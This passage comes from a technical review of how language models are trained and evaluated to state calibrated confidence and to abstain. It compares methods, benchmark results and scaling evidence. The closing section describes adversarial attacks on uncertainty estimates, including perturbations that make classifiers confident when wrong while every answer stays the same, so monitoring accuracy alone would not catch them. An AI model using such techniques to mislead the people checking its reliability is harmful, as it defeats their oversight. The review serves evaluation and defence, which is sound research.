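The stated confidence of the model trained with ordinary rewards was no better than chance at separating its correct answers from its wrong ones. RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and more than halved it elsewhere, with little change in accuracy. Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward. When Damani and colleagues asked the ordinary model to analyze its uncertainty first, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

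Damani and colleagues acknowledge that transfer was incomplete, since an ECE of 0.21 is still large. On unfamiliar questions, the model also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be true. RLCR wasn't always the best at ranking, either. On HotpotQA, the ordinary model's token probabilities had a higher AUROC (0.72). Rescaling could have lowered their ECE without changing the ranking, but the study didn't test this. When the researchers trained on mathematics instead, a separate judge model had the same ECE as RLCR on familiar problems but a higher AUROC (0.78 compared with 0.67). The judge was a fine-tuned 7-billion-weight model, so it roughly doubled the size of the system.

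### Supervised repair after reinforcement learning

A developer can try to repair an overconfident model by fine-tuning it. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) started with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, whose original post-training ended with reinforcement learning. They trained three copies on the same questions for 1,600 steps each, one with supervised fine-tuning, one with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, and one with DPO.

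On classification tasks, they used the probability of the chosen label as the confidence. On open questions, the model answered first, and they then asked it whether the answer was correct:

confidence = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

The averages over seven tests were:

| Version | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
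| Reinforcement learning | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Supervised fine-tuning improved both calibration and ranking. The other two methods both lowered ECE, and only DPO made the ranking worse, although according to the abstract both made confidence less reliable. These two methods mostly failed to repair the existing damage.

The training objectives explain much of the difference. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. A model judging whether it is correct receives an average reward of 0.60 if it always outputs "Yes" but only 0.52 if it outputs "Yes" 60% of the time, so a right-or-wrong reward pushes the probability of "Yes" toward 1. In supervised fine-tuning, the loss is lowest when that probability is 0.6. The problem is the right-or-wrong reward rather than reinforcement learning itself, because RLCR uses the same kind of learning algorithm with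 a different reward.

The repair also made confidence thresholds useful. In one experiment, the model looked up documents whenever its confidence fell below a threshold. Before the repair, its confidence was usually close to 0 or 1, so raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions that triggered a lookup only from 25% to 31%. After the repair, the same change increased the share from 2% to 84%. But the repaired model was only slightly better at choosing when to look something up. It gained 8.3 points of accuracy with lookups on 19% of questions, while the unrepaired model gained 7.9 points with lookups on 22%.

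All seven tests came from the same benchmarks as the training data. The experiment therefore shows that a developer can correct a model's confidence on known tasks, but it did not test whether the correction carries over to new ones.

### Better calibration with a worse ranking

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) did test transfer in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. Their method, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. They sampled 50 replies to each math problem from Qwen3-8B and gave each reply a confidence target halfway between the model's success rate on that problem and the reply's score, which is 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. If the model solves a problem 30% of the time, the target is 0.65 for correct replies and 0.15 for wrong ones.

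A model that can't tell these replies apart should learn to state their average, 0.30, and so be calibrated. A model that could recognize every error should state 1 for right replies and 0 for wrong ones, so the targets would be too far from those extremes. CalibSFT trains confidence on all the replies but reasoning only on the right ones, so that the model doesn't learn to imitate its own mistakes.

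The table gives averages over eight unfamiliar sets of questions:

| Version | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 45.4% | 0.657 | 0.469 |
| CalibSFT | 46.4% | 0.612 | 0.255 |
| RLCR | 44.0% | 0.694 | 0.312 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 45.7% | 0.713 | 0.182 |

CalibSFT alone nearly halved the calibration error, but the model got worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. It may have learned mainly to state lower confidence. On familiar math problems, the same training improved this ability, raising AUROC from 0.719 to 0.799, so a test limited to those problems would not have shown the decline.

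Adding RLCR reversed the decline, and the combination beat RLCR alone on all three measures. Wang and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. In reinforcement learning, a model learns only from what it writes, and the three models they examined stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of replies. They prove that the push toward any confidence value is proportional to how often the model already writes it, so a model that almost never states 0.3 is slow to learn when to state it. CalibSFT uses equal numbers of training replies for each target confidence, which gives the model practice with the whole range before reinforcement learning begins. CalibSFT improved AUROC and ECE for all five reward methods they tried.

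### Announcing what an error costs

People who can't retrain a model can still change its instructions. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) prompt the model to state its confidence as a number, give it principles of truthfulness and humility, and tell it the payoffs: 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". A model with a chance p of being right earns 2p − 1 on average by answering, so it should answer only when p is above 0.7.

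Whenever the model abstained, Zong and colleagues made it give its best guess. This shows whether the model had withheld an error or a right answer, which the abstention rate alone doesn't show. On PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure subjects, GPT-5 mini withheld 64% of its errors and 19% of its right answers. The gap, about 44 percentage points, measures how well the abstentions targeted errors.

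Zong and colleagues compared I-CALM with a simple threshold on stated confidence, set so that the model answered the same share of questions. The threshold produced the larger gap for GPT-5 mini, at 48 points. I-CALM produced the larger gap for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite (38 points against 33) and Llama-3-8B (49 against 28). The paper's headline improvement of 28.7% is the average of an 8% decline, a 16% gain and a 78% gain, so it comes mostly from Llama, the oldest of the three models.

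The models also didn't follow the payoffs closely. GPT-5 mini was right in 64.5% of the answers it chose to give, so it averaged 0.29 points per answer, less than the 0.4 it would have earned by abstaining. All three models would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. In a version without the principles, raising the penalty for an error from 1 to 100 points barely changed the share of errors withheld, from 48% to 47%. When abstaining earned 40 points and a right answer still earned 1, abstaining always scored higher than answering, yet GPT-5 mini gave 68% of its right answers.

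Moon's 12 versions of openly released models showed the same weakness when the prompt offered "I abstain" as a reply. Without that option, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 reduced abstention by 5.5 percentage points. One version made inconsistent decisions on 40% of the questions, such as declining to answer at one threshold and answering at a stricter one. At a threshold of 0.75, all 12 scored worse than a model that always abstains. According to Moon, the four leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested did abstain more as the threshold rose, but at 0.75 and 0.9 they also scored worse than constant abstention.

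Moon's prompt supplied an estimate of the models' chance of being right, in case they lacked a usable one. With this estimate, the 12 versions averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly. This suggests the models had difficulty applying the rule, although some seemed to rely partly on their own estimates.

Fine-tuning helped only partly. After training on thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, a 7-billion-weight OLMo 3 model answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at the more lenient threshold of 0.3. Training on four thresholds produced the right order, with 64% answered at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. But when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt at 0.75, the model answered 93% of questions, so the abstention it had learned wasn't dependable. These results come from one model and a small training set, and a Qwen model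 given the two-threshold training did better.

### Moving the threshold outside the model

A program can apply the threshold instead. Moon made each model answer every question, asked it in a new conversation whether the answer was correct, and rescaled the probability it gave to "true" using questions with known answers. The program released an answer only if the rescaled probability exceeded the threshold.

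At a threshold of 0.5, where a wrong answer loses one point, the models would have got about 47 of every 100 questions right if they had been forced to answer them all. With the "I abstain" line, they gave about 6 right answers and 1 wrong one, for a net score of 5 points. The outside threshold let through about 32 right answers and 14 wrong ones, for a net score of 18. Its advantage was uncertain at 0.75 and very small at 0.9.

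This test took its known answers from the same question sets. When Moon fitted the rescaling on TriviaQA and applied it to the more obscure questions in PopQA, the program released too many errors and scored worse at 0.75 than it would have by always abstaining. Fitting the rescaling on PopQA and applying it to TriviaQA gave a cautious rule that worked well at 0.5. With an outside threshold, a stricter setting never releases more answers, but the answers it releases may still be unreliable.

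Conformal abstention adds a guarantee about errors. The developer takes n questions with known answers and records the model's confidence in each of its answers. The developer then picks the lowest threshold at which the number k of wrong answers above it satisfies

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the tolerated error rate. With 999 questions and α = 5%, the threshold can let through at most 49 wrong answers. If the next question comes from the same source as the 999, the probability that the model answers it and is wrong is at most 5%. This holds for any model and any confidence score, because the new question is no more likely than the others to be one of the worst cases.

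The guarantee limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the model doesn't answer. Suppose a model is wrong 28% of the time and its confidence scores are useless. The rule can meet the 5% limit by withholding about 82% of the answers, but 28% of the remaining answers are still wrong. The guarantee is also an average, so a model can meet it while being wrong much more often about obscure people than about famous ones. It no longer holds when users start asking different kinds of questions, which is also when Moon's simpler threshold failed.

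Users usually want to know how many of the answers they receive are wrong. Zong and colleagues describe rules that use confidence intervals to guarantee a limit on this error rate. If a model gives 59 answers above a threshold fixed in advance and all are right, a developer can conclude with 95% confidence that its error rate above that threshold is below 5%. If the developer instead tries ten thresholds and picks the best, a standard correction raises the requirement to 104 answers without an error. This guarantee also applies only to questions from the same source as the test questions.

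### A gate that isn't part of the network

Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, describes a "composite abstention architecture", but it sits entirely outside the model. It combines an instruction to abstain when evidence is insufficient with a gate that calculates

support deficit = 1 − (A + P + C) / 3

A is the agreement among three sampled answers, P is how similar the answers stay when the question is reworded, and C is the share of the answer's main words that appear in the supplied text. The gate blocks the answer if the deficit exceeds 0.55.

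Hintsanen tested three OpenAI models on 50 questions, ten of each kind: answerable, unanswerable, with conflicting sources, with related but insufficient text, and with pressure to answer. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, combining the gate with the instruction did as well as the instruction alone, with 98% correct behavior and no hallucinations. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the combination raised correct behavior from 94% to 96%, a difference of one question. With the gate alone, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini hallucinated on seven of the ten questions with conflicting sources because they consistently chose one source and repeated it.

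A second test, with 100 questions and no supplied text, doesn't show that the gate can separate right answers from wrong ones, because it counted every abstention as correct. The gate blocked all 100 answers, while GPT-3.5-turbo followed the instruction to abstain on only 62 questions, but a program that never answers would also get a perfect score. Hintsanen writes that the gate would add no value if a larger study found no improvement over the instruction alone. The small study already found no improvement for two of the three models.

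### Costs, losses and transfer

The methods differ widely in cost and in how far their makers tested them:

| Method | Extra work per answer | Effect on right answers | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 249 tokens instead of 92 on HotpotQA, or 113 without a written analysis of uncertainty | Accuracy fell by 0.9 points on HotpotQA | Large improvement, but ECE still 0.21 |
| Supervised repair (Xie and colleagues) | One short follow-up question for open tasks | Average accuracy rose by 3.8 points | Not tested |
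| CalibSFT, then RLCR | A stated confidence | Accuracy on new tasks rose by 0.3 points | ECE 0.18 and a better ranking |
| I-CALM | A longer prompt | Withheld 12–20% on PopQA | Beat simpler versions of the prompt in 14 of 15 combinations of model and question set |
| Outside threshold (Moon) | A follow-up check of each answer | Withheld about a third at t = 0.5 | Failed in one direction, worked in the other |
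| Composite gate | About 22 calls to the model | Withheld one of ten for two models | Little evidence |

The third column doesn't rank the methods fairly, because the first three lose few right answers partly by having their models answer everything, and they would lose more with a threshold. RLCR has the best evidence among the trained methods, because Damani and colleagues tested it on new tasks against strong alternatives, and Wang and colleagues later improved on it. Its written analysis accounts for most of the extra tokens, and leaving it out raised ECE on HotpotQA only to 0.09. When retraining isn't possible, a threshold on stated confidence is a sensible first choice, provided someone can check it on a few hundred questions like those users will ask.

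### A fair trial against a built-in method

None of these studies compares an added method with one built in before post-training. The IDK-tuning study came close, but it ran the comparison before any post-training, and Qchohi and Rossi's six-layer experiment used very different optimizer settings for its two versions.

A fair trial would pretrain two models, one in the ordinary way and one with the built-in method. One copy of each would then be post-trained with ordinary rewards and another with calibration rewards, making four models. The central comparison is between the ordinary model trained with calibration rewards and the built-in model trained with ordinary rewards. The built-in model trained with calibration rewards would show whether combining the two approaches works better than using either alone.

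Several things would have to be the same for all four:

- The number of weights, the source material for pretraining and the total computing power. A built-in method that needs extra computation should be compared with an ordinary model that received the same amount.
- The post-training questions and the effort spent on tuning. The best settings may differ between models, so the researchers should search for them equally hard each time.
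- The labeled questions available for rescaling. If an outside threshold uses 1,000 known answers, the built-in model's confidence should get the same help.
- The computing power per answer. A gate that makes 22 calls should face a rival that may also sample 22 times.
- The share of questions answered. The researchers would compare error rates at the same coverage, then force a guess on every blank to count the right answers lost.
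- The grading of abstentions. In Moon's study, changing the grader reversed some conclusions, because many replies abstained without saying so in the first sentence.

The test should include kinds of questions that appeared in neither the post-training data nor the rescaling data, since CalibSFT harmed ranking only on unfamiliar tasks. It should also be large. An 80% chance of detecting the difference between error rates of 10% and 8%, at the usual 5% significance level, requires about 3,200 independent answers from each model. Repeating the training from several random starting points would show whether a difference comes from the method or from chance.

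Finally, the researchers should fine-tune all four models on an unrelated task, such as programming, without rewarding calibration, and repeat the test. This would check the argument that built-in honesty depends less on later rewards. If the built-in model kept more of its calibration, it would have an advantage that current tests of added methods can't reveal.

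## Whether calibration and abstention hold up with scale

Researchers would probably run such a trial on small models first, because pretraining four large ones would be very expensive. The result would matter for deployed chatbots only if it also held for much larger models. It might not, because larger models could become well calibrated or learn to abstain without a special design, or the design could lose its advantage as the network grows.

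### Calibration at different sizes

Nakkiran and colleagues found that even base models with fewer than a billion weights can be well calibrated on direct answers. A small model that gets 20% of questions right and a large one that gets 60% right can both have an ECE of zero, but the larger one is more useful because it can give more answers with high confidence.

The effect of size is harder to isolate after post-training, since developers may post-train their large and small models differently. In image classifiers, the early link between size and overconfidence didn't hold for newer designs, which is another reason not to extrapolate.

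### When networks stop disagreeing

Disagreement among the networks in an ensemble is a sign of ignorance. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, argues that this disagreement shrinks as the networks get larger. He accepts earlier findings that uncertainty estimates generally improve with size, so his objection is only about disagreement.

He starts with a case he can prove. Suppose someone trains many networks, divides them into groups, averages the predictions within each group, and measures how much the groups disagree. The larger a group is, the closer its average comes to the average over every network that the training could have produced. Disagreement between the groups therefore shrinks toward zero as they grow, even though the individual networks differ as much as before.

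The invented chemist Mara Velt shows what gets lost. Suppose that half the networks are certain she was born in Haiti and the other half are certain she was born in the Dominican Republic. With many groups, the entropy formula for ensembles gives these averages:

| Networks in each group | Total uncertainty | Disagreement between groups | Uncertainty within each group's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
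| 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 0.69 | 0.005 | 0.69 |

The total doesn't change, so the groups don't become overconfident about Velt. But a group of 100 gives each country about 50%, as it would for the question about Hispaniola, where both countries are correct. The formula now counts nearly all of the ignorance as variety.

Kirsch hypothesizes that one wide network already behaves like an ensemble, because its layers add up contributions from many units. An ensemble of large networks would then be an ensemble of ensembles. To test this, he trained ensembles of ten simple networks at several widths to recognize handwritten digits. Wider networks disagreed less with one another, both on digits and on pictures of clothing, which they had not been trained on, while their accuracy stayed about the same.

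Yet uncertainty distinguished clothing from digits slightly better in the wider networks. This is possible because disagreement can shrink on all inputs and still be greatest on the unfamiliar ones. In the table, a rule that flags any disagreement above 0.1 catches the Velt question with groups of four but not with groups of ten. A rule that flags the 5% of questions with the most disagreement could still catch it. A developer who reuses a threshold from small networks on large ones is therefore likely to miss ignorance that ranking questions by disagreement would still reveal.

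The ranking also got worse in other experiments. Kirsch divided 24 image classifiers into groups and found that larger groups were slightly worse at distinguishing photographs of house numbers from the animals and vehicles in their training data. However, there were 24 groups of one classifier but only two groups of 12, and disagreement is harder to measure with so few. Kirsch also cites earlier work by Fellaji and Pennerath, who found a significant decline for wider networks trained on photographs but not for those trained on digits.

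The lost disagreement may be recoverable. Kirsch took a single wide network that classified digits and selected ten different subsets of its weights, each of which still classified well. Together, the subsets recovered much of the disagreement of a real ensemble. However, he had optimized them to be different, so some disagreement was expected, and their combined entropy was worse at detecting images of clothing than the original network's entropy. Kirsch says his results fit the hypothesis but other explanations are possible.

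He also suggests a link to the theory of infinitely wide networks, in which he says every random starting point leads to the same predictions. That is too strong for the standard version of the theory, where networks start out as different random functions and keep some of their differences on inputs far from the training data. The theory therefore doesn't imply that disagreement between networks must vanish on those inputs, where it is most needed.

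Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, raise a different objection to ensembles. They compared an ensemble with one larger network of similar accuracy, and found that the single network could match its uncertainty estimates and its robustness to unfamiliar data. Disagreement among the ensemble's members didn't meaningfully improve its uncertainty estimates on such data. The members disagreed most on the inputs where a larger single network also improved most. This suggests that ensembles do well mainly because they predict well, which a developer can also achieve with a larger network. But a single network provides no disagreement to measure, so it may not be able to separate Velt from Hispaniola even if it matches an ensemble's overall performance.

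Neither study tested language models that write text. If the collapse occurs in them, it would affect methods that rely on disagreement between networks or between samples of their weights. It wouldn't directly affect an "I don't know" token or training on pairs of answers, because these get their signal from the training target. Variational Routing adds only about 1% to a model's computation, so this needn't prevent its use in large models. But Li and Wicker tested it on three models from different families, which is too few to show how its benefit changes with size. To find out, researchers would have to train a design and its ordinary counterpart at several sizes and check whether the gap between them closes as the models grow.

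### Questions that have no answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested abstention in 20 models on 20 datasets. The datasets include questions that have no known answer, lack a necessary detail, rest on a false premise, concern matters of opinion, or depend on outdated information. For example, "How long will the drive take?" lacks a necessary detail if the user hasn't given a destination.

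"AbstentionBench: Reasoning LLMs Fail on Unanswerable Questions" concludes that abstention is an unsolved problem and that making models larger is "of little use". Fine-tuning models to reason made abstention worse by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning models are most directly trained on.

The result for size is not very surprising. Larger models store more facts, but no fact about roads establishes where a user wants to go. The model has to detect that the destination is missing and point this out. But in the IDK-tuning experiments, every question had an answer, and the larger models answered more of them correctly while using the "I don't know" token. A model could therefore improve greatly on one kind of test without improving on the other.

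Rewards probably explain much of the damage from reasoning training, since a model trained only on solvable problems is never rewarded for saying that a problem can't be solved. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) supports this explanation. It reports that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't, and it proposes a method that makes them abstain more often. If the models already have this information, making them larger isn't the obvious solution.

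The models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier. Several newer reasoning models decline to answer far more often, at least when asked for facts they don't know.

### Right answers, attempts and errors

In September 2025, OpenAI compared two of its small reasoning models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong and left 1% unanswered. The newer one, GPT-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong and left 52% unanswered. Judged on accuracy alone, o4-mini would rank slightly higher, although it made almost three times as many errors.

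In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found that SimpleQA has some incorrect reference answers, repeated questions and an uneven mix of topics, and they built a cleaner set of 1,000 questions. Both OpenAI models were tested on the same flawed benchmark, so its flaws are unlikely to explain a difference of 49 percentage points in their error rates.

More recent figures come from Omniscience, a test that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced in November 2025. Its questions cover business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and the sciences. The company publishes three numbers for each model:

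- Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
- The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that the model didn't answer correctly, including those it left blank.
- The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so blanks count as zero.

If a is accuracy and h is the hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers is h × (1 − a), and

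net score = 100 × (a − h × (1 − a))

Any two of the three numbers therefore determine the third, as well as the share of questions the model attempted. The table combines published values with others calculated from them. It does not count partly correct answers as attempts, and all values are rounded.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Attempted | Wrong among those not right | Wrong among attempts | Net score |
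|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Original test* | | | | | | |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 94% | 86% | 39% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 91% | 73% | 26% | 43 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 19% | 82% | 51% | 23% | 44 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 51% | 7% | 58% | 15% | 13% | 44 |
| *Revised test* | | | | | | |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 90% | 69% | 24% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 63% | 11% | 7% | 54 |

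The figures for GPT-5.5 come from Artificial Analysis' results of about April 2026, and the figures for Fable on the original test come from Artificial Analysis' results after Astra's release. Tom's Hardware's *Google Gemini 4 Argon* gives the accuracy and hallucination rates of Argon and Astra. Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* gives Astra's hallucination rate as 54% instead of 51%, which would lower Astra's net score by only one point. The bottom two rows come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026).

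Argon and Astra have the same net score, although Astra gives 12 more right answers per 100 questions and about 12 more wrong ones. These cancel out because the net score subtracts one point for each error, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.5 in the marking scheme of Kalai and colleagues. At a threshold of 0.75, where an error loses three points, Argon would score 29, Astra 6 and Fable −5. With no penalty for errors, Fable would come first. These calculations assume that the models would give the same answers under every rule. This may be roughly true, since Moon and Zong and colleagues found that several models barely responded to stated penalties.

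Argon's lower error rate doesn't prove that it is better at detecting which of its answers are likely to be wrong. To match Argon's results, Astra would have to withhold 24 more answers per 100 questions, and about half of those would have to be wrong. Since 23% of Astra's attempted answers are wrong, the answers withheld for low confidence would only have to be about twice as likely to be wrong as its average answer. A confidence threshold applied outside the model might well achieve that.

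The hallucination rate can also mislead because it can rise when a model learns more. A model might get 40% of questions right and 20% wrong and leave 40% blank. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't get right, which is a third. If it then learns the answers to three quarters of the questions it left blank, it gets 70% right and still 20% wrong, but its hallucination rate doubles to 67%. This may partly explain why some very accurate models have high rates. At the other extreme, a program that refused every question would have a rate of zero, and the lowest rate in the results after Astra's release was 1%, for a very small model called MiniCPM5-1B.

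A model's hallucination rate therefore doesn't indicate its size. Risk and coverage together are usually more informative to a user than the hallucination rate.

The two versions of the test also can't be combined. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' net scores. But Argon's hallucination rate is 4% on the revised test, compared with 15% before. Removing questions that a model answers correctly doesn't change its rate, because the calculation excludes those questions. Something else must have changed, perhaps the grading or the model's settings, so the drop isn't good evidence that Argon itself improved.

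News reports sometimes confuse net score with hallucination rate. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) calls Carbon the least likely to hallucinate. Carbon has the highest net score, but Argon has a lower hallucination rate.

### Progress without a known cause

When the original test was new, only four of 40 models had a net score above zero, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Gemini 3 Pro led with 13. About a month later, TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reported a hallucination rate of 91% for one of the most accurate models at the time. The best net score rose to 33 by about April 2026 and to 44 after Astra's release in September. Deployed models have become better at avoiding wrong answers, but these figures don't show whether size, network structure, pretraining or post-training was responsible.

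The closest thing to a controlled comparison is between Gemini 3 Pro and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored the 33. In Artificial Analysis' results of about March 2026, their accuracy was almost the same, at 56% and 55%. The newer model's net score was 20 points higher than Gemini 3 Pro's at launch, so most of the gain must have come from fewer wrong answers rather than more knowledge. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), describes the model as based on Gemini 3 Pro and refers readers to the earlier card for its architecture. This suggests that a developer can greatly reduce wrong answers without redesigning the network, but it doesn't prove it, because the architecture could have changed without the card disclosing it.

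Google's later model card is no more informative. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, a commentary on the model's documentation, Zvi Mowshowitz describes a 14-page card that lists the usual kinds of data and training methods. He also notes that hallucinations are down.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes filtered training data and reinforcement learning, but its section on training doesn't describe the architecture. OpenAI says its improvements to Astra's alignment range from the composition of the pretraining data to the grading during reinforcement learning. If some of these changes made Astra more honest about what it doesn't know, part of the effect could be built in under the wide sense and part not, and nobody outside OpenAI could separate the two. Neither OpenAI's description of training nor Mowshowitz's summary mentions a component designed to represent uncertainty, though a company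 could be using one without announcing it.

OpenAI's own test of factual errors doesn't separate knowledge from abstention either. The company took ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported a factual error by an earlier model, and checked whether Astra made any error and whether it repeated the reported one. Astra did both substantially less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but it could have done so by knowing more, abstaining more or making fewer claims. The choice of conversations may also favor Astra. If some of them came from Sol, they were selected because users had reported that Sol made an error.

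Another test in the same card comes closer to abstention. OpenAI gave each model a task that would normally require a web search, made the search tool unavailable, and counted how often the final reply failed to mention this. At the highest reasoning effort, Sol left this out ten times as often as Astra. A model can discover that a tool is missing by trying to use it, but it has no such sign when it has never learned a fact, such as someone's birthday.

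Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview reports right, wrong and uncertain answers separately, according to the summary *Honesty & Hallucinations*. On an internal set of hard factual questions, the model answered 60.1% correctly and expressed uncertainty on 12.9%, which leaves 27% wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 41% correctly. Mythos Preview evidently has much more factual knowledge, but it still gave about two wrong answers for every uncertain one.

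## How calibration and abstention fare under attack and pressure

Benchmarks such as Omniscience don't try to make a model misjudge its own confidence, but some users and operators might. Four kinds of disturbance can affect a model's confidence:

- Random noise changes an input without any aim.
- An attacker chooses changes to an input that produce a wrong answer or the wrong confidence.
- A user applies pressure in conversation, for example by disputing a correct answer.
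- Training rewards a show of certainty or doubt that doesn't match what the model knows.

A model can withstand one kind of stress and fail under another. The most direct comparisons of noise and deliberate attacks come from studies of image classifiers, and some of these studies test networks designed to represent uncertainty.

### Bayesian networks under noise and attack

A Bayesian neural network could withhold its answer if its many weight settings disagreed about an image that someone had tampered with. Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Attacking Bayes* with four ways of approximating the Bayesian posterior. The most exact was Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC). Its samples approach the true posterior, but it is practical only for networks with up to a few hundred thousand weights.

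The attacker knew every weight and could make only small changes to each image. On handwritten digits, the HMC network's accuracy fell from 99.3% to 0.6%, and an ordinary network's fell from 99.3% to 1.1%.

Feng and colleagues also tested whether uncertainty could be used to detect the altered images. They mixed equal numbers of clean and altered digits, withheld the most uncertain answers first, and averaged the accuracy of the remaining answers across all withholding rates. Under attack, the best possible score is 87.5%, random withholding scores about 50%, and the worst possible score is 12.5%. With random noise instead of an attack, a network can approach 100% because it still classifies the noisy digits correctly.

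| Method | Random noise | Attack on answers | Attack on answers and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 99.95% | 63% | 60% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 99.97% | 25% | 27% |
| Variational, over weights | 99.98% | 35% | 20% |
| Variational, over functions | 98.8% | 39% | 18% |

Noise hardly affected any of the networks, but under attack three of the four did worse than withholding answers at random. Those three were more uncertain about the clean digits than the altered ones, even when the attack targeted only the answers. Feng and colleagues describe all four methods as failing, which slightly overstates HMC's failure, since its 60% is still above chance. But HMC fell to 41% on pictures of clothing. A closer approximation to the posterior may offer some protection, but HMC is far too slow for a large language model.

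Earlier studies had reached much more hopeful conclusions. One reported that an HMC network kept 97% accuracy under attack. Feng and colleagues corrected coding errors that had weakened the attack, and accuracy fell to 2.2%. Another study had found that epistemic uncertainty could detect attacked images. After similar corrections, epistemic uncertainty detected them no better than chance, and no better than total uncertainty did.

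Li and Wicker measured Variational Routing's stability under random noise, so their result is weak evidence that the router would resist inputs chosen to mislead it.

### Evidential networks and their defenders

Evidential networks output an amount of evidence for each label, and they should output little evidence for an image unlike their training data. In *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020) tested four evidential designs on photographs of animals and vehicles.

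One design got worse at detecting attacked images as the changes to them grew, even though larger changes should be easier to notice. Its detection score was 67 for small changes, on a scale where chance is 50, but 31 for the largest. This is almost the lowest value the measure allows, so the network was consistently more certain about the altered images than about the originals. Other attacks targeted uncertainty directly by disguising photographs of house numbers, which the networks had never seen in training, as familiar material.

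Kopetzki and colleagues also report that high certainty stopped indicating right answers, with one design's score falling from 98 to 10 under a moderate attack. Part of this drop occurred simply because the attack made fewer answers right. On their measure, the expected score for ranking answers at random equals the share that are right.

They then tried training the networks on altered images. To test the result, they calculated the share of images that a network would correctly keep in the "familiar" or "unfamiliar" category despite small changes. For the design called EvNet, at the lowest noise level, the shares were:

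| Training | Familiar images | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 53% | 55% |
| With attacks on answers | 29% | 97% |
| With attacks on uncertainty | 39% | 78% |
| With random noise | 59% | 93% |

Kopetzki and colleagues conclude that robustness on both familiar and unfamiliar images is hard to achieve. Training with attacks mostly improved robustness on one kind while reducing it on the other, but training with random noise improved both for this design. At the next noise level, robustness improved only on unfamiliar images, and the share for familiar ones fell slightly, from 58% to 57%.

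Later papers give mixed accounts. *AEGIS* (2026), in its background section, cites other researchers' recent studies as showing that evidential learning improves the detection of attacks. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) reports that training evidential networks on attacked images is sensitive to the strength of one penalty in the loss and can become ineffective. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) proposes a version of such training for classifiers that can abstain.

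### Changing confidence without changing answers

An attacker can defeat abstention without changing any answers. In *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) altered images so that classifiers became less confident when they were right and more confident when they were wrong. Every predicted label stayed the same, so a company that monitored only accuracy would not notice the attack. The attacker does need to know, or guess well, which answers are right.

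The measure of damage was the average error rate over all levels of coverage. A random ranking of answers gives the classifier's ordinary error rate, and a useful ranking gives a much lower one. For one classifier with 77.7% accuracy, the attack raised this average from 6.9% to 55.3%, close to the 55.8% that would result from ranking every wrong answer above every right one. Almost all of the 20% most confident answers would have been wrong.

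Ensembles resisted better. The table shows results for copies of one network design, when the attacker had full access:

| Classifier | Before attack | Smaller changes | Changes up to ten times larger | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 7.0% | 26.9% | 55.5% | 24.0% |
| Ensemble of 3 | 6.5% | 17.7% | 53.3% | 22.8% |
| Ensemble of 5 | 6.4% | 15.5% | 52.3% | 22.4% |
| Ensemble of 10 | 6.3% | 13.4% | 51.1% | 22.2% |

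Under the smaller changes, the ensemble of ten still ranked its answers much better than chance, while the single network did worse than chance. All of them failed under the larger changes. The smaller changes are also less realistic than they seem, because they amount to about an eighth of one brightness step in an ordinary image file with 256 levels, and saving the image would normally round them away. The larger changes are limited to about one step.

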